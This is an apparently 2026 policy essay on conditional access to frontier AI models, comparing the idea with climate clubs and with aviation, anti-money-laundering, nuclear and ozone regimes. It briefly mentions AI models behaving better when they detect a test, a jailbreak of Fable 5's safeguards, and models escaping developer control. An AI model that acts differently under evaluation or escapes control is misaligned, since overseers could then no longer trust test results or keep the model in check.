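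Even those figures hold only if the test resembles real use. An attacker looks for a wording that works and tries it repeatedly, while a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little time or the wrong tools. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI therefore asks assessors to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. Without those details, a good safety score may only reflect a lack of effort by the testers.

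Officials had tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch, yet a single jailbreak led to the June order three days later. The jailbreak showed that the safeguards could be bypassed, but not that the bypass mattered, since much weaker models could write the same exploit code. Even when a test finds a failure, someone still has to judge how serious it is.

A forum would therefore be wise to certify a particular version of a model for a limited time, and to suspend the certificate if a serious failure is found. It could be much more confident about whether users had met their duties. For example, whether the hospital company cancelled an old password within a day has a definite answer that will not get harder to find as models improve.

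## Would conditional access change what countries do?

Even if auditors can tell whether companies follow the rules, governments still have to want the rules. Following them costs money, and much of the benefit goes to foreigners. A country that keeps hackers off its companies' accounts protects banks all over the world. It also gains when other countries do the same, even if it does nothing itself, which economists call free-riding. Altman's plan tries to overcome this by giving countries a private reward, access to frontier models, for doing something that mostly helps others.

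### Clubs and their dues

In economics, a club is a group whose members share a benefit that they can deny to outsiders. Members contribute because they would otherwise lose the benefit. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) applied this idea to carbon emissions. If ten equally large countries each look after only themselves, each counts just a tenth of the damage its emissions do, and the world's carbon price ends up at a tenth of the efficient level. Members of his proposed club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

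Nordhaus simulated the climate club with 15 countries and regions, four carbon prices, and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, none of them joined at any carbon price. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or more brought them all in. In one example, where the other rich countries had already joined, the United States was $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club with no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside it with a 4% tariff.

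The club largely failed at a carbon price of $100 a ton. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, but the penalty for staying out does not, so most countries preferred to pay the tariff. An AI forum would face a similar limit, because a country that stayed out would lose the same access to models however demanding the standards were. The forum could probably get countries to adopt undemanding rules, such as keeping records of who uses a model, but it would have much more trouble with a rule that made a country give up its own AI industry.

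Nordhaus described the club as an idealised blueprint and assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, let them retaliate, and their simulated club still achieved between 33% and 68% of the best possible cut in emissions. The result depended on which countries founded the club. The European Union and the United States together could get every country to accept a carbon price of $53 a ton. Adding China raised this to $89, because fewer important trading partners were then outside the club.

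No government has tested Nordhaus's proposed climate club, which would penalise outsiders, so the evidence for climate clubs comes from simulations. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, points out that the G7's own Climate Club is inclusive and that even G7 members would probably struggle to agree on enforcement. The Montreal Protocol on ozone, however, did restrict trade with non-members.

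Researchers had applied similar reasoning to AI before Altman did. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested, as one of its more speculative ideas, offering safe technology to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that countries may all gain from common safety standards while each has an incentive to ignore them, and that tying access to compliance could weaken that incentive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents such rewards as a way to attract states not at the forefront of AI.

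Some countries seem interested in access. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who gets frontier models and on what conditions. Whether they would accept an auditor in return depends on which models they could get without one.

### A worked example

A small model makes the trade-off clearer. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that frontier access is worth A = 100 to a country over the life of a certificate, that its best substitute is worth S = 70, and that compliance costs C = 20. An honest member ends up with A − C, or 80, and an outsider with 70. The country joins if

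A − S > C.

Here access is worth 30 more than the substitute, which covers the cost of 20.

Once inside, the government could secretly neglect its inspections and save g = 10. It would then have 90 if nobody noticed. If the forum caught it, the country would lose its membership and fall back on the substitute, worth 70. With p as the chance of detection, honesty pays if

A − C > (1 − p)(A − C + g) + pS,

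which simplifies to

p > g / (A − S − C + g).

With these numbers, the chance of detection must exceed 10/20, or one half. If the substitute's value rises to 75, it must exceed 10/15, or two thirds. At 85, access is worth only 15 more than the substitute, so the country doesn't join, however good the inspectors are.

Countries would stop complying before they gave up membership, so a forum could keep all its members while most of them quietly broke the rules. With a substitute worth 79, the country would still gain slightly (by 1) from joining, but it would comply only if the chance of detection were at least 91%.

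*The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post about developers, also separates the decision to join from the decision to obey. Its author has no formal training in game theory, but the algebra is sound. It also includes the chance that the authorities punish an honest party by mistake, which the example above leaves out. Because of that chance, a heavier penalty deters cheating but also makes joining riskier for honest parties.

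Loss of access could be a heavy penalty for a country that had come to depend on it. Suppose that hospitals have built their systems around a frontier model, so that losing it leaves the country with 55 instead of 70. Honesty is then the better choice if the chance of detection is above 29%. But the government might also lose access through no fault of its own, and if it thinks the chance of this is above 40%, it is better off not joining. The American order of June 2026, which cut off Anthropic's customers although they had broken no rule, gives it some reason to worry. Dennis and colleagues say more generally that a country that has planned around promised benefits may be more vulnerable after losing them than it was before.

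### When the substitute is good enough

Open-weight models, which trail the frontier by roughly three to seven months, limit how low S can fall. As they improve, the forum has less to offer. Dennis and colleagues warn that efforts to share AI's benefits may be redundant if the market spreads them anyway. The market has already spread them widely. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open-weight models hundreds of millions of times. As of January 2025, OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine from ChatGPT.

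Most governments therefore already have what Altman's forum would offer them. Unless the forum took frontier models away from non-members, S would be almost as high as A, and governments would have little reason to join.

Conditional access is a stronger incentive in cyber defence than in ordinary office work, because the lag matters more to a bank under attack than to a tax office. It is also stronger in a country that lacks the chips to run open-weight models well, because S is lower there.

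A may also be low in the poorest countries. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. They calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly, but a health ministry that cannot keep its clinics online will still get little from a better model.

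Rich countries with strict AI laws might join readily because they already do most of what the standards require, but then membership would change little about their conduct. Conditional access would make the most difference in countries that can make good use of frontier models, have no frontier developer, and would not otherwise adopt the rules. Brazil and Indonesia might fit this description. Both have also signed up to China's WAICO, which requires no audits.

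### Countries that build their own models

The United States gains almost nothing from guaranteed access to American models, so for it S is about equal to A. China has its own developers and would gain a few months at most. Any restraint on these two countries will therefore have to come from something other than access, even though they have the laboratories whose conduct matters most. A reckless training run at the frontier could do more damage than a careless hospital.

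Fear of a shared disaster might lead countries to slow AI development even without conditional access. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and each firm holds back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

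Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that develops a model in secret can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a rule that made laboratories disclose their unreleased models might restrain the two countries more than any offer of access.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that agree to pause frontier development. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could catch up with the frozen frontier ever faster, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement is sustainable for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring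 extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. These figures depend on assumed values, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the number of months.

Both models suggest that leading powers would restrain themselves only if they took the danger seriously and could see what each other was doing. Neither model depends on one country supplying the other with AI.

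### Threats that hurt the supplier

Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it. Many other sanctions hurt both sides. When Europe penalises Russian energy companies, for example, Europeans are likely to pay more for energy. Denying access to a model is more like the energy sanctions, because the developer loses a customer, perhaps to a Chinese rival.

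The American government might still exclude a country, since it would not bear most of the lost sales. But this would work against its own policy. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials want to promote American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets, and an excluded country would be an obvious customer for those adversaries. Shutting out an ally, as the June order did to the EU's cybersecurity agency, also weakens a shared defence.

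A government tempted to cheat will consider both how likely the forum is to notice and how likely it is to act. In the worked example, suppose inspectors catch 80% of cheats but the forum expels only half of those caught. The chance of expulsion is then 40%, which is below the 50% needed to deter cheating.

The threat of expulsion is most believable against countries that buy little. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* lists low expected profits among the reasons companies neglect poorer countries, so a developer would lose little revenue if they were expelled. It would lose more if Japan were. The forum could publish its rules for expulsion in advance, which would make it more embarrassing to spare a large customer, but expelling one would still be just as expensive.

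The penalty would also bear little relation to the harm a country does by staying out. Nordhaus found that a 2% tariff on countries outside a climate club would roughly match the damage they did by not joining. The tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year, while its staying out would do $16 billion of harm to others. But the loss from being denied a frontier model depends on how much a country uses it. A small state that shelters many criminal hackers might buy few American models and lose very little.

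### Making membership worth more

The forum could respond by also offering members early access to new models, which would raise A without raising S. In the worked example, if early access is worth an extra 10 to members, the required chance of detection falls from one half to one third. The country whose substitute is worth 85 would also join, but the chance of detection would have to exceed two thirds to keep it compliant. The benefit would be brief if everyone else got the model a few weeks later.

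Security help is valuable too, but withdrawing it is a poor way to penalize a country that broke the rules, because doing so would also put the members at risk. Tools that protect a foreign hospital network, for example, may stop an attack from spreading to the supplier's own hospitals. The United States similarly shares satellite position data with other governments, including China's, because everyone benefits when satellites don't collide.

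Computing power is probably the strongest inducement, since even an open-weight model needs chips to run. Supplying chips only to members would make membership more valuable and open-weight models less useful to outsiders. Money would be more flexible, but Nordhaus warns that payments can destabilise a club. If three countries split a gain of 300 equally, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and two countries can upset any new split in the same way.

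*Side-payments*, a simulation study of climate clubs, is more optimistic. It finds that one or two large emitters could use payments to build a large club if the global benefits of cutting emissions were at least about three times the costs. But those payments would total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Governments would have good reason to doubt a promise that large, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

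Giving members a say in the rules costs much less and might matter a great deal to a government that resents taking orders from Washington. It would also let members steer the forum away from standards they found expensive, which would lower the cost of compliance (C) but might lower safety too.

Helping countries comply may be the most promising option. The forum could train regulators and pay for audits, which would lower C, and lowering C by 10 has the same effect on the decision to join as raising A by 10. Unlike early models or chips, this help does not give anyone a dangerous capability.

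### Could the reward add to the danger?

Wider access means more people who might misuse a model. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing resources such as chips could create more frontier developers, who might cut back on safety testing to keep up with one another. They also cite research suggesting that technology that helps a country catch up could lead it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. In Gan's example, the trailing country initially gets about four fifths of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If access to the leader's models spreads that knowledge faster, the leader could safely pause for less time.

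The effect of conditional access depends heavily on what the forum shares. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, but describes the line between them as fuzzy. Monitored use of a model on its developer's servers seems to share benefits, which is safer, while a large supply of chips for training seems to share power. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* would likewise combine wider access with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

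Conditional access to models already on sale in most countries would add little danger and might reduce it, because customers would have to meet standards they can now ignore. The extra rewards are riskier. A country can get ordinary office help from an open-weight model, so the forum's most attractive offers would be capabilities that open models cannot yet match, such as the hacking ability of Mythos. Suppliers have safety reasons to withhold these capabilities, but without them the forum might have too little to offer a country content with open models. If the forum did offer them, one member with poor security could let them reach the people the standards were meant to stop.

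## What happened when other fields tied benefits to compliance?

Governments have offered benefits in exchange for following safety rules before. Altman's examples were aviation, finance and nuclear energy. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is another example, because it restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Most of these arrangements have lasted for decades, so there is some evidence of whether they changed what governments do.

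### Aviation

In aviation, the benefit is access to foreign airports. An airline needs a foreign country's permission to run scheduled flights there, and that country can limit or refuse permission if the airline's home government supervises it poorly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the common standards and has audited how well countries apply them since 1999.

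ICAO's auditors examine each country's aviation authority rather than individual airlines. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, the auditors drew on 790 questions about matters such as how the authority trains its inspectors and whether it resolves the safety problems those inspectors find. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors.

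Between 2014 and 2024, the average ICAO audit score of 159 countries rose from 62.47% to 68.67%. Individual scores changed much more. In repeat audits, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. Countries also found it easier to set up a regulator than to carry out regulation. Scores for laws, organisation, staff and technical guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, while those for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems rose by about 3.7.

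Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began, although traffic has grown. ICAO gives the audits part of the credit, along with better technology and other safety measures, but its figures can't be used to separate their effects. Spence (2013), a master's thesis, found that countries complying more fully with ICAO standards had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their airline industry. This is encouraging, but a competent government would probably comply more fully and have fewer deaths even without audits.

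ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the penalties come from the countries that airlines want to fly to. The best-known system belongs to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which began rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team of inspectors and a lawyer typically visits a country for a week and checks eight elements of its oversight. A country that fails on any of them goes into Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add more, and those that don't yet fly there cannot start. American airlines must also suspend their codeshares, under which they sell seats on that country's airlines as their own, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. An airline can therefore lose business because of its government's poor oversight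 even if its own safety practices are good, as a company could under Altman's plan.

An FAA policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) reports that two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies, and that 90% of rated countries had since reached Category 1. The FAA cites this as broad evidence that the programme works. But it drops countries from the list when they have no flights to the United States and no other significant dealings with the FAA, so some countries that failed may have left the figures without improving.

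Mexico's experience is better evidence that the threat of a downgrade makes governments act. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and did not restore its rating for more than two years. In October 2026, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026), Mexico still had Category 1 but needed to resolve 21 findings before a final decision in February 2027. The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) gives December as the deadline for resolving them. To avert another downgrade, Mexico is giving its aviation authority more money and 100 new staff, according to the German report *FAA-Herabstufung*. Few other penalties produce a response as easy to trace, although the 2021 downgrade evidently did not fix the authority permanently.

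The threat of losing a benefit has little effect on a country that no longer wants the benefit or has already lost it. The FAA (2022) downgraded Russia's air safety rating in April 2022. The United States had closed its airspace to Russian airlines seven weeks earlier, so they had no American routes left to expand.

An AI forum could audit national regulators much as ICAO does, since an AI regulator also has laws, staff and records to examine. The comparison is weaker for the technology. An airliner stays in service for decades with few basic changes, while a developer may replace its best model several times a year. A plane crash also leaves wreckage for investigators, whereas nobody may notice when a customer misuses a model. ICAO issued its audit questions in 2020 and revised them in 2024, which would be far too slow for frontier models.

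The auditing body also needs steady funding. Almost every government cares about aviation safety, yet ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found that the programme relied on borrowed staff and on funding that was not assured from year to year, and that three of its eight audit areas had no dedicated officer.

### The money-laundering lists

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its lists can make it harder for a whole country to do business with banks, even though it controls no banks itself. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a model for the G7* recommends it as a template for AI because it began with a few rich democracies and now has 40 members, including China.

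The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates each country's laws against money laundering and terrorist financing and, increasingly, whether those laws work. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix the problems under closer monitoring. Those on the blacklist are not cooperating, and the FATF asks other countries to take precautions against them, up to cutting business ties. In early 2021, the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea, while the grey list contained 19 countries (Kida and Paetzold, 2021, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*).

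Grey-listing works because banks depend on one another to move money across borders, even though it doesn't formally restrict any transaction. A small country's bank that wants to receive dollars, for example, usually needs an account at a larger foreign bank. Once the FATF lists the country, the larger bank has to check the smaller bank's payments more carefully and runs a greater risk of punishment by its own regulator if it misses something. It may therefore decide that the account isn't worth the trouble.

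Kida and Paetzold studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of GDP. Both studies measure flows against GDP in the same quarter.

The estimates differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing. Banks can often see a listing coming and may cut their exposure during the evaluation, and the study leaves out that earlier adjustment. In both studies, some of the apparent effect of listing may come from the poor regulation that led the FATF to list the countries, since that may put investors off anyway. Several older studies, many using annual data, found small effects or none. One that used monthly payment records found that listed countries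 received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no consistent change in the payments they sent. On balance, the evidence suggests a real penalty, probably nearer the lower estimates if only the effect of the listing itself is counted.

The penalty does seem to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing as the FATF recommends. It is much less clear whether the lists reduce crime. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results concern financial flows and do not show that money laundering fell. Kida and Paetzold found signs that a little of the missing money had moved into informal channels, where it would be harder to police.

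Critics also object to who bears the losses. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies, especially those most open to trade and foreign capital. They cite research suggesting that listing can trap poor countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which governments pass the required laws but change little else. Listing is also associated with less foreign aid. Even after leaving the list, countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows. A bank that has closed an account must pay to set up the relationship again and may choose not to.

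An AI forum could copy this mechanism. If governments held developers liable for harm done by customers in badly regulated countries, developers would charge those customers more, check them more closely or stop serving them, without being ordered to. They would probably drop the poorest customers first, as banks do. But being listed would hurt a country less than it does in banking, because people there could still download open-weight models, whereas a bank account exists only in the books of the bank that keeps it.

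### Carney's comparison

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), to which Mark Carney likened Altman's forum, has much gentler methods. Only OpenAI has reported the comparison, through an unnamed official quoted by Semafor and Chris Lehane in The Logic. But it fits what Carney was saying at the time. *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days before the lunch, he warned that the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed the danger of relying on a few AI models, and compared it with the risks that built up before 2008.

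The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks for weaknesses that could spread through the financial system. Its members promise to follow international standards and let other members review how well they do so. In return, they mainly get a safer financial system and a seat in discussions of the rules. A country that gets a bad review faces embarrassment and perhaps some pressure from its peers, but no bank has to stop dealing with it.

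The banking rules of the Basel Committee show what this approach can achieve. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites them as a model. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the committee in 1974, though the paper mistakenly says that G7 leaders created it after the financial crisis. The committee wrote the rules known as Basel III after that crisis. They require banks to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money so that they can absorb larger losses, and the biggest international banks now do so. The rules bind banks, as Brookings says, but only because national regulators enforce them.

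Governments have more freedom than banks to depart from the Basel rules. In 2014 the Basel Committee's reviewers judged the European Union's version of Basel III "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted certain derivatives that banks trade with ordinary companies. The EU kept the exemption, and its banks lost no access to foreign markets as a result. Most governments adopted most of Basel III because they had just paid for a banking crisis and wanted safer banks themselves. Peer review probably helped keep them to it, but it could not make a large economy give up something it valued.

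An AI forum like this would need the same sort of shared fear. It would address Carney's worry about dependence well, because members could examine how many hospitals or banks relied on one model and prepare for its loss. The FSB is already paying attention to AI, and its chair, Bailey (2026), warned of the risks from frontier models in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Making access depend on an annual audit would do less to ease Carney's worry, since it would give customers one more way to lose a model suddenly.

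### Nuclear energy

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of its nuclear material. In return, Article IV affirms its right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls on members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge. The treaty also commits members to negotiate towards disarmament, and many of those without nuclear weapons complain that the five have not honoured that commitment.

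The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice quickly if the country is missing a "significant quantity", which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the agency's board finds a breach, it can stop technical help, ask for supplied material back and report the country to the UN Security Council.

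Iraq passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the declared material, but they did not find the undeclared work on enriching uranium, some of it at the same site. The scale of this work became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors ask about more activities and visit more places, but a country has to accept it separately.

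Inspectors detected North Korea's false reporting, but the bargain still failed. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a closer inspection and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 the United States persuaded it to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. That deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the treaty the following January, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows any member to leave on three months' notice, so a country can gain knowledge as a member and keep it after leaving.

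India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested its first nuclear explosive, made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992, the group generally refused to supply any country, except the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty, unless it allowed inspections of all its nuclear facilities. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from this rule. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and continue its pause on nuclear testing, but it did not have to give up its weapons or open its military sites.

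Supporters argued that India already had nuclear weapons and that some inspection was better than none. But countries that had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for trade saw India, a large and friendly market, get the trade while keeping its weapons. An AI forum would be similarly tempted to make an exception whenever an important customer refused the standards.

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 or 20 that President Kennedy feared there might be by 1975. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu concluded in 2016 that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the greater readiness of countries with no interest in nuclear weapons to join. American alliances and pressure on would-be nuclear powers also kept the number down. But the treaty's reward for members, help with peaceful nuclear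 technology, may have encouraged proliferation. Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although some of them may have sought it because they already wanted a bomb.

Uranium suits this kind of inspection far better than AI does. It is scarce and hard to enrich, and inspectors can find out whether any is missing by weighing the stock. If a thief copies a model's weights, the original file stays in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Specialised chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium because inspectors can count them. From the count, they could estimate how much computing a country could do, but they would need further evidence to distinguish a dangerous training run from a harmless use such as weather forecasting.

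### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has had the best results. It aimed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Trade with members was the benefit that outsiders could lose. Article 4 required members to stop importing the chemicals from countries that had not joined, then to stop exporting to them, and to ban imports from them of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as air conditioners. Countries that had not joined were exempt if they could show that they met the rules.

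Countries report each year how much of each chemical they make, import and export, and these reports are the main check on whether they comply with the treaty. A committee reviews the figures and first tries to help countries that fall behind. The parties can ultimately suspend a member's privileges, including its right to trade in the chemicals as a member.

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

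The economist Scott Barrett largely credits the trade restrictions for this near-universal membership. The threat to impose them was credible because they cost members little. A country that refused to import an outsider's refrigerators protected its own manufacturers, and each new member shrank the market left to those outside. Members rarely had to carry out the threat. Nordhaus later proposed the same kind of club for the climate.

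Other conditions were unusually favourable. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could profit from selling the replacements. The American government calculated that the cuts were worth making even if the United States acted alone. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, the promise of a fund to pay for new equipment. China and India joined only after the fund was agreed, so the trade threat had not been enough to bring them in.

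The parties also considered restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell how a factory had cleaned a board. The import ban that Trager and colleagues proposed for goods designed with uncertified AI would face the same problem.

Cheating did occur. In 2018, scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. A second study traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Official reports would not have revealed the breach. It was detectable because anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such worldwide trace.

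CFCs also resemble hosted models in that users depend on continued supply, which helps the enforcer. Spray cans run out and leaking air conditioners need refilling, so a country cut off from new supplies soon notices. A country cut off from a hosted model notices even sooner, but one that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

### Why some bargains worked better than others

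| Regime | Benefit | Test | Penalty | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audits and FAA ratings | Air routes, especially to the United States | Audits of the national aviation authority | No new US flights or codeshares | Average ICAO score up from 62% to 69% in ten years |
| FATF | Easy dealings with foreign banks | Evaluation of laws and how well they work | Public listing, which makes banks wary | Capital inflows fall by an estimated 1.3% to 7.6% of quarterly GDP; effect on crime unclear |
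| FSB | Financial stability and a seat at the table | Peer review | Embarrassment | Stronger banks, but some governments keep exemptions |
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Peaceful nuclear technology | Accounting for nuclear material | Loss of help; referral to the Security Council | Nine nuclear-armed countries; Iraq and North Korea cheated |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in the chemicals and products containing them | Annual reports, with measurements of the air as a check | Trade restrictions | Every UN member joined; about 99% of the chemicals phased out |

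The most effective penalties do little harm to the enforcer. An FAA downgrade strands no passengers because existing flights continue, and it may help American airlines, which can still add routes while their foreign rivals cannot. Banks drop risky customers to protect themselves. Nuclear exporters, by contrast, lose sales when they refuse a customer, which helps explain India's exemption.

An AI forum could borrow the FAA's method by letting a country that failed an audit keep the models it already used but refusing it new ones until it had fixed the problems. The hospital software would keep working and the developer would keep most of its revenue, so governments would be more willing to impose the penalty. The penalty would be mild at first and become more severe as newer models came out, which would give a government some time to respond, as Mexico's is doing.

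A second condition for success is that outsiders cannot get the benefit elsewhere. An airline barred from US airspace cannot fly to New York, and a country shut out of dollar payments has only poor substitutes. Countries can find a substitute a few months old for most AI capabilities, so a penalty copied from aviation would probably have less effect.

Help with compliance mattered most where governments were willing but poor. China and India joined the ozone treaty because it offered them money, and ICAO's low scores for surveillance suggest that many aviation authorities still lack the people to do what their laws require. Many countries seeking access to frontier models would have to create an AI regulator from nothing. Without help, they might pass the required laws but not enforce them, as some grey-listed countries are said to do.

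## Who would belong, and would China be one of them?

An AI forum could include China from the start or admit it later. The International Atomic Energy Agency had both the United States and the Soviet Union as members when it began in 1957. China joined the Financial Action Task Force 18 years after the G7 founded it. Either approach can work, but an AI forum could hardly wait 18 years for the country whose companies make the best open-weight models. Its founders would also have to decide whether to admit countries, companies or both, and whether all members should have the same rights and duties.

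### A few democracies or every major power

Altman suggested starting with the countries at the G7 summit. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that France had also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. The forum would therefore begin with about a dozen countries and the European Union.

The best argument for a small group is that its members can trust one another. Allies that already share intelligence can tell one another how a model's safeguards fail without informing an adversary, and governments find it harder to keep filing false reports where journalists and courts are independent. Altman made a more political argument in 2024, writing that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian governments would use it to "cement and expand their power", with "no third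 option" (quoted by Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that Amodei argued along similar lines at Évian, proposing structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that would exclude China.

A small group could also cover most of the world's computing power. Tanner and colleagues report that, according to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. But most of the computing power outside a club of democracies would be in China, whose companies publish the weights of many of their best models. If one of those companies released a dangerous model, the club's members would face the consequences even if they had followed their own rules.

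Small groups don't always agree quickly either. The G7 has its own reporting framework for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process, which it updated in May 2026. The texts its leaders issued at Évian a month later did not mention it.

The argument for including every major power is that they are rivals. An American laboratory that fears a Chinese competitor has a reason to cut its testing short, and an agreement that leaves China out cannot remove that reason. But including every power makes the rules weaker and slower to agree on. All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and some participants in a policy meeting later that month complained that the Geneva discussion had stayed abstract, even though it did not have to produce binding standards.

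A forum could avoid some of this trouble by letting membership differ from rule to rule. Almost every government would want a warning when a model escapes its developer's control, so a rule on reporting such incidents could have very wide membership. Far fewer governments would let foreign auditors into their data centres. A short list of duties for all members, with more duties for a smaller group, looks more promising than a single set of rules designed for either group.

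### Countries, companies or both

The main reason to make countries the members is that only governments can force an unwilling company to comply. Companies could join faster because they don't need a parliament's approval, but they could also leave, and their joining would not stop the US government from cutting off a customer. Brookings wanted the G7 to accept the AI companies' offer of shared standards only if governments and civil society joined the process. Altman's article combined both approaches, with countries as members and audits for the companies inside them.

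The two levels can conflict. Suppose the hospital software company meets every standard but its government has not joined. Under Altman's design, the company apparently could not qualify. There are two reasons to exclude it. A government would have less incentive to join if its best companies already had certificates. A government outside the forum could also order the company to hand over its account, and no member's regulator could prevent it. But the hospitals would lose a useful service because of a decision they did not make.

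The forum could let such a company apply directly if it paid for a foreign auditor and agreed that a member country's courts could hear any dispute. The resulting certificate might cover only models already on general sale, not early releases, so that the company's government would still have a reason to join.

Without that option, the company might open an office in a member country, such as Singapore, and serve its home hospitals from there. If the certificate depended on where the office was, any well-funded company could avoid the exclusion by renting an office in a member country. If it depended on where the users were, auditors in Singapore would have to check logins at hospitals they had no right to visit. Altman's article does not specify which rule would apply.

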